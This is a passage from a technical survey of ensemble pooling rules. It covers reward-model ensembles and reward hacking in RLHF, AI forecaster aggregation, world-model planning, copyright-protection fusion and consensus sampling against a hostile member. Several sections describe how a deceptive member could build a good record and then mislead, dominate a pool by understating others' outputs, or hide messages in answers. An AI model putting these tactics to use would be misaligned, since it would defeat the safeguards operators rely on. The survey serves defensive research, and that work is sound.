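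This average is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the four "Yes" probabilities. A full logarithmic pool would also divide that mean by a normalising constant, and leaving out this step makes the score harder for one evaluator to inflate. Suppose three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.1. Even if the fourth is completely certain of "Yes", the geometric mean is only 0.18, whereas a full logarithmic pool reaches 0.86 if the fourth gives 0.999999. The collapse therefore probably needed several evaluators to fail together. Rentschler and Roberts inspected the outputs and saw that the model had found templates that most of the evaluators endorsed, which is consistent with this explanation.

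The experiment shows that an average can fail even when no single member can raise it much. The training objective has no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same average would work with one.

Giving the evaluator outside evidence helped more than adding evaluators. In a further test with the model as its own evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in some of the evaluation prompts. Accuracy stayed stable through extended training when 10% of prompts contained the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. This result fits Afrin and Shihab's proof that a shared error cannot be detected from scores alone.

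### Recent comparisons with conservative rules

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, build the variety of an ensemble into one reward model. They copy the feed-forward layers of a language model to make eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a router chooses among the others for each token. After training on preferences, they merge the experts into a single set of parameters, giving the always-active expert a weight of 0.75 and fitting the remaining weights on 1,000 preference pairs.

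They compared this model with ensembles of four separately trained reward models by training policies on each with PPO, using a KL coefficient of 0.01. GPT-4.1 nano judged the resulting policies in pairs. The policy trained on the best version of the merged model won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ensemble mean and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. It won 23.9% and lost 13.7% against the policy trained on the variance-penalised score, and won 28.3% and lost 11.5% against the one trained on the ensemble minimum. A version of the merged model trained with fewer active experts produced a policy that lost to the ensemble-mean policy but beat those trained with the two conservative rules, the variance penalty and the minimum.

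These results suggest that the mean was the best of the three ensemble rules, although the ensembles were not compared head to head. If one bad member had been the main problem, the minimum should have had an advantage. The merged model did not remove over-optimisation either, since its gold reward still fell after peaking. Its main practical advantage is speed, since scoring with four separate models took about four times as long.

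*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) protects training from reward hacking without an ensemble. Its algorithm draws several outputs for each prompt and calculates each output's advantage, which is its reward minus the group average. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, so an error that flips an advantage's sign pushes the policy the wrong way.

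For each output, they calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip that sign:

Δ = |advantage| / distance of the output's features from the group's average features

They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how much error to guard against. Suppose two outputs both have an advantage of 0.5, with feature distances of 5 and 20, and ε is 0.05. The first has a Δ of 0.1, so its advantage falls to 0.25. The second is more unusual and has a Δ of 0.025, so its advantage falls to −0.5. Training then makes the second output less likely, although the reward model rated it above average.

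The comparison included an ensemble of three reward models with a variance penalty. Its members were smaller than the single reward model that the other methods used, to keep the total size similar. The table shows each trained policy's win rate, in percent, against human-written reference responses, according to a gold reward model.

| Task and policy | Single reward model | Variance-penalised ensemble | Sign-based method |
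|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than a single larger model on all four summary tests but better on both instruction tests. The size of the members may explain some of the worse results, but Ono and colleagues found that larger members did not help in the Pythia 1B case. The sign-based method was usually the best of the three, but it still needed a KL penalty, and with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 it failed to stop the gold reward from collapsing.

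The sign-based method in effect uses many slightly altered copies of one reward model. The copies differ only in the final layer, so the method can miss errors in the earlier layers. Since it uses only one reward model, its success is weak evidence on whether one member can exploit a pool. The table does show that a penalty for disagreement can do more harm than good when the members are weak.

### When one reward takes over

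A single reward can dominate training even if it contains no error. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on the sum of two rewards, such as one point for a correct answer and one for a short response. In one example, a model trained only for correctness solved a problem in 205 tokens, while a model trained on the sum gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens.

Li and colleagues explain this by saying that the brevity point is easier to earn. Suppose no response can earn both points, a bare guess always earns the brevity point, and a serious attempt earns the correctness point 90% of the time. Guessing has the higher expected reward, 1 against 0.9. They prove that, in a simplified version of a common training algorithm without a KL penalty, the policy will end up always guessing, even if it starts out mostly making serious attempts. The proof covers any rule that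 treats the two rewards alike and gives some credit for earning only one. The minimum gives no such credit, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But if no response can earn both points, the minimum is always zero and the model can't learn anything from it.

Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another. Li and colleagues instead count the second reward only when the first has been earned. They choose which reward comes first by briefly training on each alone and picking the one that changes the policy least. Qwen3-4B solved 22.0% of problems at least once in four attempts when trained on the plain sum, compared with 58.1% when trained with their rule. Its responses under the rule were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking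 in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same drift towards easier rewards when each reward is valid.

This is the clearest experimental case of one member controlling an average, but the members were measuring different things. Five reward models that estimate the same quality would not normally make it so easy to raise the average through one member, although one of them could do so by accident, for instance by giving high scores to a particular phrase.

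### No test with one corrupted member

None of these experiments deliberately corrupted one member of the ensemble, and searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no reinforcement-learning run that did. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino came closest with a misleading artificial reward, but their system used it only to choose among existing answers.

Studies of AI judges are more relevant to the choice of aggregation rule than to training. *RoPoLL* (2026) replaces the mean with a geometric median for panels in which a minority of judges is contaminated, but it deals with evaluation rather than training. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, compared the median and the mean for 168,383 sets of three judges' scores. On the two measures that called for the most professional judgement, using the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05. If two judges give 1 and the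 third gives 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. One judge can therefore often move an average noticeably, although the dissenting judge may be right.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses ensembles to search for poor responses that a reward model scores highly, then adds them to the model's training data. This makes later reinforcement learning more stable but takes about three times the usual compute. The method may miss a response that every ensemble member overrates, so it works better against individual members' errors than against shared ones.

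A researcher could test this directly by altering one of five reward models so that it gives b extra points to any response containing a harmless marker phrase, then training separate policies on the mean, the median and the minimum. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a phrase that appears in one in a million of the reference model's responses should appear in about half of the responses from the policy trained on the mean once b reaches 6.9. If the phrase did not affect the other four models' scores, the median and the minimum would barely change, however large b became.

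## Pooling AI forecasters and predictive models

Forecasts have an advantage over reward scores because they can eventually be checked against what happened. An operator can compare pooling rules on resolved questions and give more weight to forecasters with good records. No rule is best for every panel, though, because the right way to combine forecasts depends on how the forecasters made them.

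### Matching the rule to the evidence

Suppose two AI forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim show that 0.55, 0.63 and 0.57 can each be the correct combination, depending on where the reports came from.

The linear pool is correct when the reports describe alternative cases. For example, a question about "Cambridge" might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, and the event has a probability of 0.3 under one and 0.8 under the other, its overall probability is the average, 0.55.

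Multiplying the odds is correct when the forecasters start from the same even prior and then see independent evidence, as when one looks at an image and the other reads the accompanying text. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8 have odds of 3 to 7 and 4 to 1, which multiply to 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63. With any other prior, the product counts the prior twice. If two forecasters have learned nothing and both repeat a base rate of 0.3, the pooled forecast is 0.16, so the operator has to divide the product by the prior odds.

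As noted earlier, the logarithmic pool suits forecasters who share the same evidence. But two calibrated forecasters with the same prior and the same evidence would agree, so they could not report 0.3 and 0.8. Two overconfident forecasters could, if they had independent evidence and each reported twice the log-odds that their evidence supports. Averaging their log-odds is the same as halving each one and adding the results, which gives a pooled probability of 0.57.

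Tammet and his co-authors measured the loss from choosing the wrong rule by simulating 100,000 rounds of each case. A gambler splits their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled probability, at even odds. The table shows how much growth the gambler loses per question, in bits, compared with someone who knows the correct probability. One bit is a factor of two in wealth, and the lost growth equals the extra log loss from using the pool.

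| How the reports arise | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative cases | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

A loss of 0.089 bits per question leaves the gambler with about 1/478 of the better-informed gambler's wealth after 100 questions. The logarithmic pool has the smallest worst-case loss in this table, which is a modest argument for using it when the operator doesn't know how the reports arose. Counting only correct yes/no answers would not reveal these differences, because all three rules, when combining the same two forecasts, always give probabilities on the same side of 0.5.

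AI forecasters often read the same news and learn from much of the same text, so their evidence partly overlaps. In a simulation where each report combined one shared observation with one private one, the best fixed multiplier for the log-odds still lost 0.044 bits per question. The right correction varied by question, depending on what each forecaster had seen.

### Extremising

A common compromise for partly shared evidence is to average the log-odds and then multiply the result by a factor d greater than one:

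pooled log-odds = d × average of the members' log-odds

This is called extremising, because it moves the pooled probability away from 0.5. With d = 1, the formula gives the equally weighted logarithmic pool, and with d equal to the number of members, it multiplies their odds. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to two papers from 2014. In one, Satopää and co-authors controlled the strength of the correction with a single parameter. In the other, Baron and co-authors gave two reasons for extremising: the probability scale compresses forecasts towards the middle, and each forecaster knows some things that the others don't.

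*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that when forecasters have different amounts of information, moving their pooled forecast slightly closer to 0 or 1 is more likely to help than to harm. The proof concerns a method closely related to the logarithmic pool. It assumes that each forecast is the correct probability given what that forecaster knows, so it doesn't cover an overconfident forecaster.

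Extremising gives an overconfident member more influence, because the factor d multiplies its exaggerated log-odds along with those of the other members. For forecasts of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001, the logarithmic pool is 0.09. With d = √3, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed, the pooled forecast falls to 0.018. If the event happens, the pool's log loss rises from 2.4 to 4.0, although two of the three members gave the event even odds.

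Tests of extremising on AI forecasters have given mixed results. They mostly use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (one or zero). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the web and runs ten times per question. On one set of questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, the mean of its runs scored 0.1140. Multiplying the log-odds of that mean by √3 improved the score to 0.1076, and extremising the average log-odds gave 0.1085. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same factor to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 and found that the forecaster's Brier score got 1.7% worse, so the right factor can evidently differ between generations of models.

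### How ensembles of language models score

In an early test, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*) compared the median forecast of twelve language models with the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people on 31 yes/no questions from a live tournament. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, but with 31 questions they could easily have missed a real one. The models' average forecast was well above 50%, although the outcomes split almost evenly, and pooling cannot remove a bias towards "yes" that the models share.

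Recent systems do more than take a median. Cassi AI's system, the top entry on ForecastBench in July 2026, collects forecasts from several models and has another language model read their reasoning and write the final forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also within the margin of error.

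Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating. ForecastBench also gives entrants the market price for questions taken from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. If every member of an ensemble starts from the same price, their agreement partly reflects the same evidence, and extremising the pooled forecast would count the price more than once.

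Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of the best bots with ten professional forecasters on live questions. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team is scored against the professionals, with zero meaning equal accuracy. Its average score was −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37) over 99 questions in spring 2026, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

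Metaculus also varied the size of the bot team. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored about −2. Beyond ten, adding lower-ranked bots made the team worse, until performance levelled off at about 50 bots. A median limits the effect of one bad bot, but it doesn't protect the team when mediocre bots outnumber good ones.

### Mean, median or average log-odds

When the pool's members are repeated runs of one system, the choice of simple pooling rule hardly matters. In *AIA Forecaster*, a single run scored 0.1182, while the mean, the median and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts all scored between 0.1138 and 0.1142. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found that averaging log-odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities over up to five runs. Murphy's system normally kept each run's forecast between 0.02 and 0.98,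 which also limited how far one run could move the average. If four runs give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.98, the logarithmic pool is only 0.69.

The pooling rules differ more when the members are different models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for forecasts without web access. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the mean had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, and the logarithmic pool did worse than both. All three did worse than always answering 0.5, which suggests that many of the models were confidently wrong. Confident forecasts influence the logarithmic pool more than the mean or median, so it should do badly on a panel like this.

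Peng and colleagues ran a larger comparison using forecasts from 70 models on ForecastBench. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, with the models in each group having answered the same questions, and measured how often a pair of weaker models could match the best model in its group. They tested both pools with equal weights and with weights fitted on half of the data. The fitted weights could not be negative, but they did not have to sum to one. The table covers 1,121 pairs.

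| Rule | Matched or beat the group's best model | At least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Linear, fitted weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds, fitted weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |

Fitting the weights mattered much more than choosing between the two equally weighted pools. The fitted linear pool may owe part of its lead to a correction that the fitted log-odds pool cannot make. If the linear weights sum to 0.8, two forecasts of 0.5 become 0.4, which offsets a shared bias towards "yes". In the log-odds pool, the same forecasts stay at 0.5 whatever the weights. The figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because some questions had several related parts that the random split could divide between the two halves of the data.

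Averaging log-odds separately for related questions can also produce probabilities that don't add up to one. Suppose two members of the pool give three candidates chances of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Averaging the log-odds for each candidate gives pooled chances of 0.500, 0.214 and 0.214, which add up to only 0.928. Averaging the probabilities directly gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to one. Language models often break such constraints even before pooling. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten runs reduced violations of this type by 42% and improved the Brier score by 6.6%.

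They did better still by training a small language model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together, which improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. *AIA Forecaster* also reports a small improvement, from 0.1140 to 0.1125, from a supervising model that runs its own searches to settle disagreements. Murphy tried a similar approach and found it worse than the mean. Such a supervisor can detect that a member misread a source, which no formula applied to the probabilities can do. But it also lets a misleading member influence the result in a new way, by writing a persuasive argument.

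### Learning weights from a record

A weaker forecaster can deserve substantial weight if it makes different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* tested this on actively traded prediction markets, where its system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). The best linear pool gave the system about a third of the weight and scored 0.106. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out reduced accuracy more than leaving out any other model, because its forecasts were less similar to the rest. They chose and scored the combinations on the same 113 questions, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

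Fitted weights can also reward models for remembering answers rather than forecasting them. Douven trained a logistic regression on 160 earlier questions, and it scored 0.241 on the 94 later ones, much better than the mean but only slightly better than always answering 0.5. Nine of its 15 weights were negative. Some of the earlier questions had resolved before some models' training data ended, so those models may have remembered the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and 44% of those that resolved later. A forecaster can therefore build a good record by accident and then do worse on questions about the future.

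Neyman and Roughgarden's method, whose guarantee for calibrated experts appeared earlier, updates the weights of a logarithmic pool after every question. As *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* describes, it works in these steps:

1. Set the weights before seeing the forecasts. An algorithm that saw them first could choose weights to imitate another rule, such as turning 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.7.
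2. Pool the forecasts and wait for the outcome.
3. For each member, take its log loss on what happened and subtract the loss that the pool expected it to have. This difference is the slope of the pool's loss with respect to that member's weight.
4. Move a little weight from members with large differences to members with small ones.

The method needs calibrated members because log loss has no upper limit, so a single forecast near zero can make the difference in step 3 very large. Calibration makes this rare. The proof also uses a very small step size, so the method would respond very slowly to a member that suddenly became unreliable. With three equally weighted members and a planned run of 10,000 yes/no questions, a member that gives 0.001 to an event that happens loses less than 0.0001 of weight. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* leaves weights that need not sum to one for future work,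 so the guarantee does not cover extremised pools.

A deceptive member can exploit any system that rewards a good record. Suppose five members start with equal weights in the linear pool described earlier, which multiplies each member's weight by the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. On each of 50 questions, one member assigns the true outcome a probability of 0.8 and the others assign it 0.7. That member's weight rises from 20% to 99.5%. If it then assigns 0.001 to an event that happens, the pool gives the event a probability of 0.005, even though the other four members give it 0.7.

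The linear pool's guarantee still holds in this case. The pool's total log loss over the 51 questions is 18.2, about the same as that of each of the other four members, because many small gains offset one large loss. But the guarantee counts every question equally, and the misleading member can forecast well until the question that matters most. The calibration assumption behind Neyman and Roughgarden's method rules this out, but it has to hold on every question, and 50 good forecasts cannot establish that it will hold on the next one.

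### Planning with a learned model of the world

Some predictive models guide actions directly. A robot's controller, for example, may learn a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and a proposed action. The controller then searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Like best-of-K sampling, this search favours plans that the model overrates.

PETS, a method that Chua and co-authors introduced in 2018, simulates each plan many times using different members of an ensemble of models and averages the predicted rewards, which amounts to planning with a linear pool. Suppose a familiar route earns one point, and five models assess an untested shortcut. Four correctly predict zero points and the fifth predicts 20. The shortcut's average is 4 points, so PETS chooses it. PETS can recover from such mistakes because the models then learn from the real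 outcome.

An agent that learns only from a fixed set of past data can't correct itself this way. Two methods from 2020 therefore make it avoid actions whose results are uncertain. MOPO, by Yu and co-authors, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

MOPO measures uncertainty by the largest standard deviation that any member outputs for its own prediction. If all five members output a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 1, the shortcut still scores 3 points and beats the familiar route. The penalty stays small because each member's own uncertainty is low, even though the members' predictions contradict each other. MOReL, by Kidambi and co-authors, instead measures the largest gap between any two members' predictions. If the gap exceeds a threshold, MOReL ends the simulated episode with a heavy penalty, so a gap of 20 points would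 probably rule out the shortcut.

Under MOReL's rule, any single member can block a good but unfamiliar plan by wrongly predicting disaster. MOBILE (Sun et al., 2023) makes the penalty more selective by measuring how much the members' estimates of future reward from the next state differ. Disagreements that don't affect the reward then add little to the penalty. In the shortcut example, the five predictions have a standard deviation of 8, so with λ = 1 the shortcut would score −4.

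Disagreement between world models does not reveal every exploitable error. In 2024, Sims and co-authors replaced the learned world model with the true one, and existing methods failed completely. These methods simulate only a few steps and use a learned estimate of later reward. Training never corrects the estimates for states that appear only at the end of a simulation, so the agent learns to seek out states whose estimates are too high. Perfect world models would never disagree, so penalizing disagreement couldn't help. Sims and co-authors instead trained an ensemble of reward estimates and used the lowest.

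Unlike penalising disagreement, pooling the predictions can remove the disagreement from the forecast. If the five models predict normal distributions with the same standard deviation, their logarithmic pool is centred on the average, 4 points, and is no wider than any one prediction. If the faulty model's standard deviation is 0.1 and the others' are 1, the pool gives its prediction 100 times as much weight as each of theirs, and the centre moves to 19.2 points.

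The normalising constant, c, contains the missing information. With equal standard deviations of 1, −log c is 32 for the shortcut and zero for any plan on which the models agree. A planner could subtract a multiple of −log c from each plan's predicted reward, but a planner that uses only the pooled forecast discards this information. Pooling whole sequences of events can make a risky plan look safer because, as with the two-word texts, it shifts probability away from the disputed outcomes.

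## Rules designed to withstand a bad member

Watching the normalising constant can reveal that members disagree, but the operator still has to decide what to do about it. The operator can instead change the pooling rule so that one extreme forecast has less effect. The earlier three-outcome example can be used to test such changes. Two members each give A a probability of 0.98, and an outlier gives C 0.999998. C ends up with 0.82 in the logarithmic pool and 0.34 in the linear pool.

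### Flooring the probabilities

The simplest change is to set a minimum probability and raise any lower value to it before pooling. Murphy's forecasting system used a similar limit. With a minimum of 0.01, the outlier can assign C at most 100 times the probability it assigns A, while each of the other two members assigns A 98 times the probability it assigns C. The logarithmic pool then gives A a probability of 0.79 and C 0.17, however extreme the outlier becomes.

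A floor also weakens warnings from sound models. In an earlier example, two sound models gave a harmful answer odds of one to a million and a faulty model gave it odds of a million to one, so its pooled probability was about 1%. A floor of 0.01 changes the odds to about 1 to 100 for each sound model and 100 to 1 for the faulty one, which raises the pooled probability to 18%. But the pooled probability then stays at 18% however extreme the faulty model becomes.

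Floors work best when there are few outcomes. A language model might choose among 50,000 tokens, so each token's floor has to be well below 1 in 50,000, or the floors alone would use up most of the probability. A floor of one in a million would be low enough, but it would not change the outlier's forecast in the three-outcome example.

### Taking the median for each outcome

The pointwise median takes the median of the members' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, the medians are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which already sum to one. The outlier has no effect on them, and C's probability returns to 0.01.

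Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a guarantee for this rule when more than half of the members are sound. It depends on the sound members' overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any sound member gives to that output. For any set U of unsafe outputs,

median pool(U) ≤ (sum of the sound members' probabilities for U) / overlap

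The bound holds because sound members are in the majority, so the median for each output lies between their lowest and highest probabilities. The highest is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so before rescaling, the medians for the outputs in U add up to at most the bound's numerator. The medians for all outputs add up to at least the overlap. Rescaling divides by that total, so the final probability of U is at most the numerator divided by the overlap. In the example, the two sound members are identical, so their overlap is 1 and the bound for C is 0.02.

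No known method samples efficiently from this distribution when the outputs are long texts. The rescaling step also allows the manipulation described earlier, where a member raises one outcome's probability by understating another's.

### The copyright method

A related problem arises when a language model might reproduce copyrighted text from its training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half, then train a model on each half. Whatever the work, one of the two models has never seen it. They combine the models' probabilities, q_1 and q_2, in one of two ways:

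Geometric mean: p(y) = √( q_1(y) × q_2(y) ) / c

Minimum: p(y) = min( q_1(y), q_2(y) ) / overlap

The geometric mean is the logarithmic pool with equal weights, so by the earlier limit, its KL divergence from either model is at most −2 log c.

The minimum gives a stronger guarantee than a limit on KL divergence alone, which can still allow a large increase in the probability of a rare output. Since min(q_1, q_2) is never more than either probability, p(y) is at most q_i(y) divided by the overlap, for both models and every output. The same limit holds for any group of outputs, such as all texts that closely resemble a protected work.

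Suppose two models each reproduce a different memorised text half the time, give the other's memorised text a probability of one in a million, and otherwise write the same ordinary texts. Their overlap is about 0.5, so the normalised minimum gives each memorised text a probability of two in a million. The normalised geometric mean gives each about 0.0014, which is 1,400 times its probability under the model that never saw it, although the KL divergence from that model is only 0.69.

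Neither combination seems to reduce quality much. When Vyas and colleagues combined two language models with 350 million parameters, one token at a time, the average log loss fell from 3.20 to 3.16 with the minimum and 3.13 with the geometric mean. For images, they also tested a variant that starts from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output far more likely under that model than under one of the half-data models. Copies of two pictures made up about 2% of the training images. The variant rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of the 2,000 images it produced matched either picture.

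In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) found a weakness in applying the geometric mean one token at a time. With fixed equal weights, a text can drift towards a passage one model has memorised, because the rule doesn't account for how much more probable the text so far is under that model than under the other. Their method, CP-Fuse, chooses each token's distribution to minimise the larger of its KL divergences from the two models, counting the text already written. They prove that the solution is a logarithmic pool whose weights change to give less influence to the model that has dominated so far. In tests with models trained until they had memorised their data, CP-Fuse cut the reproduction of protected material more than 25-fold.

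### Why these rules fail against a hostile member

The copyright methods assume that either model may have memorised something but that neither is designed to control the result. A hostile member can exploit the same rules.

Minimising the largest KL divergence in the three-outcome example lowers the outlier's weight only from 0.33 to 0.31. Outcome C still gets a probability of about 0.75, because the rule keeps the pool equally far from the outlier and from the two members that agree.

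CP-Fuse's use of the text so far could make it more vulnerable to a bad member. Suppose it combines one sound member with the outlier, and both repeat their three-outcome forecasts at every step. If the text begins with A, the sound member has given it a probability of 0.98 and the outlier one in a million. The rule then treats the sound member as dominant and uses only the outlier to choose the next two tokens. A hostile model could therefore gain control by giving very low probability to whatever the other model is likely to write.

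The rescaled minimum does even worse. For one sound member and the outlier, the lowest probabilities are 0.000001 for A, 0.000001 for B and 0.01 for C. They sum to 0.010002, so rescaling raises C to 0.9998. The guarantee still holds, but it gives no protection here because its limit is also 0.9998, the sound member's 0.01 divided by an overlap of 0.010002.

Rescaling can cause the same failure without a hostile member. Suppose one model has memorised a text and always answers a certain prompt with it, while the other has never seen the text and spreads its probability over every possible answer. The memorised text is the only output with positive probability under both models, so the minimum and the geometric mean both give it a probability of 1 after rescaling.

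In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that models can satisfy Vyas and colleagues' definition of protection and still copy training text word for word. A single prompt containing only a work's unprotected ideas can be enough to produce the copy. The guarantee covers only one prompt at a time, so a user can also recover training data a few bits at a time over many prompts. Cohen adds that the method may still be useful in many ordinary settings.

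### Consensus sampling, step by step

Before rescaling, the minimum for one sound member and the outlier was harmless because it gave C only 0.01. The two members' distributions did not overlap on the other 0.99. Consensus sampling, the main proposal of Kalai and colleagues, lets the system leave that probability unused by giving no answer.

The operator chooses s, the number of members assumed to be sound, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The operator does not need to know which members are sound or which outputs are unsafe. For k members, the algorithm works as follows:

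1. Pick one of the k members at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that every member gives to this output, and sort the k probabilities.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output fails this test, start again. After R failures, abstain.

In the three-outcome example with s = 2, the members' average probability for A is 0.653, and the average of the two smallest is 0.490. When the algorithm draws A, it therefore returns it 75% of the time. For C, the averages are 0.340 and 0.010, so it returns a draw of C only 3% of the time. Among the answers it returns, A makes up 97% and C about 2%. These figures barely change if the outlier lowers its probabilities for A and B to one in a billion. Each attempt has a 49.5% chance of returning nothing, so with five attempts the algorithm abstains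 3% of the time.

### Proving the limit on risk

Call a member's total probability for unsafe outputs its risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that

risk of consensus sampling ≤ R × average risk of the s safest members

In any round, the probability of drawing a particular output is the average of all k members' probabilities for it. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability in step 3 cancels that average, so the round returns the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of those k probabilities.

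For each output, the average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average over any s members, including the s with the lowest total risk. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the probability of a round returning something unsafe is at most those members' average risk. There are at most R rounds, which gives the factor of R.

The proof doesn't depend on any assumption about the remaining members, who can coordinate, copy one another or report any probabilities they like. With five attempts in the three-outcome example, the limit for C is 5 × 0.01, or 5%, and the actual figure is 1.9%.

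The factor of R also limits how much information a hostile member can hide in an answer. Kalai and colleagues show that the untrusted members can do no more than choose one of R drafts written by sound members, or choose no answer. That choice can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 4 bits when R is 15. The limit applies to each answer, so a hostile member could still spread a longer message over many answers.

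### The protection comes from abstaining

In the earlier example of one sound member and the outlier, now with s = 1, each round of consensus sampling returns C with a probability of 0.01, almost never returns A or B, and otherwise returns nothing. The algorithm therefore abstains 99% of the time when limited to one round, but returns C 63% of the time when allowed 100. With unlimited rounds, it would return C 99.98% of the time, as the rescaled minimum does, so it is safe here only because the number of rounds is kept small.

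Kalai and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. If Z is the chance that a round returns anything, no rule that always answers can guarantee a risk below 1/Z times the average risk of every group of s members. For the two agreeing members and the outlier, 1/Z is about 2, so always answering would be reasonably safe, but for one sound member and the outlier it is about 100.

A sound majority keeps Z from becoming too small, provided its members overlap. If two of three members are sound, the second-smallest probability for any output is at least the smaller of the two sound members' probabilities, so Z is at least half their overlap. With an overlap of 0.2, each round returns an output at least 10% of the time, and after 20 rounds the algorithm abstains at most 12% of the time. But 20 rounds also raise the limit on risk to 20 times the sound members' average.

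### Overlap between sound models

Sound language models may overlap very little on long texts, because the same answer can be worded in so many ways. Suppose two sound models differ on each choice of wording as much as forecasts of 0.2 and 0.5 do, and an answer involves 200 independent choices. The smaller of two probabilities never exceeds their geometric mean, so the overlap is at most 0.949^200, or about 0.00003. If a hostile third model gives all these answers zero probability, the algorithm returns an answer less than once in 75,000 rounds. Running enough rounds to get an answer would make the limit on risk useless unless the sound models' risk was far below one in 75,000.

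Kalai and colleagues call the lack of overlap a crucial limitation and suggest ways to increase overlap. Short, tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas should overlap more than essays. An operator could also have several large models give hints to a small trusted model, which would write the answer in its own words.

The image experiment tested consensus sampling in favourable conditions. It used Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model, with 30 prompts. Two of the three sources generated images normally, while the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 images that the third source made. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, but consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

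Both normal sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. In that case the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which are consistent with the results for 30 prompts. The hostile source also gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image a probability of 0, which made it easy to reject. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works as designed but doesn't show how often separately trained models would agree.

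A second experiment used random 64-bit strings from two slightly different reliable sources and a third source that hid a message. The algorithm suppressed long messages much better than short ones. A one-bit message appears by chance in about half of the strings from the reliable sources, so those sources also count as risky.

The guarantee also fails when the sound members share a weakness. Some jailbreak prompts work on many models at once, and then even the s safest members may have a high risk. By contrast, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models for it to survive consensus sampling.

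### Replacing abstention with a fallback

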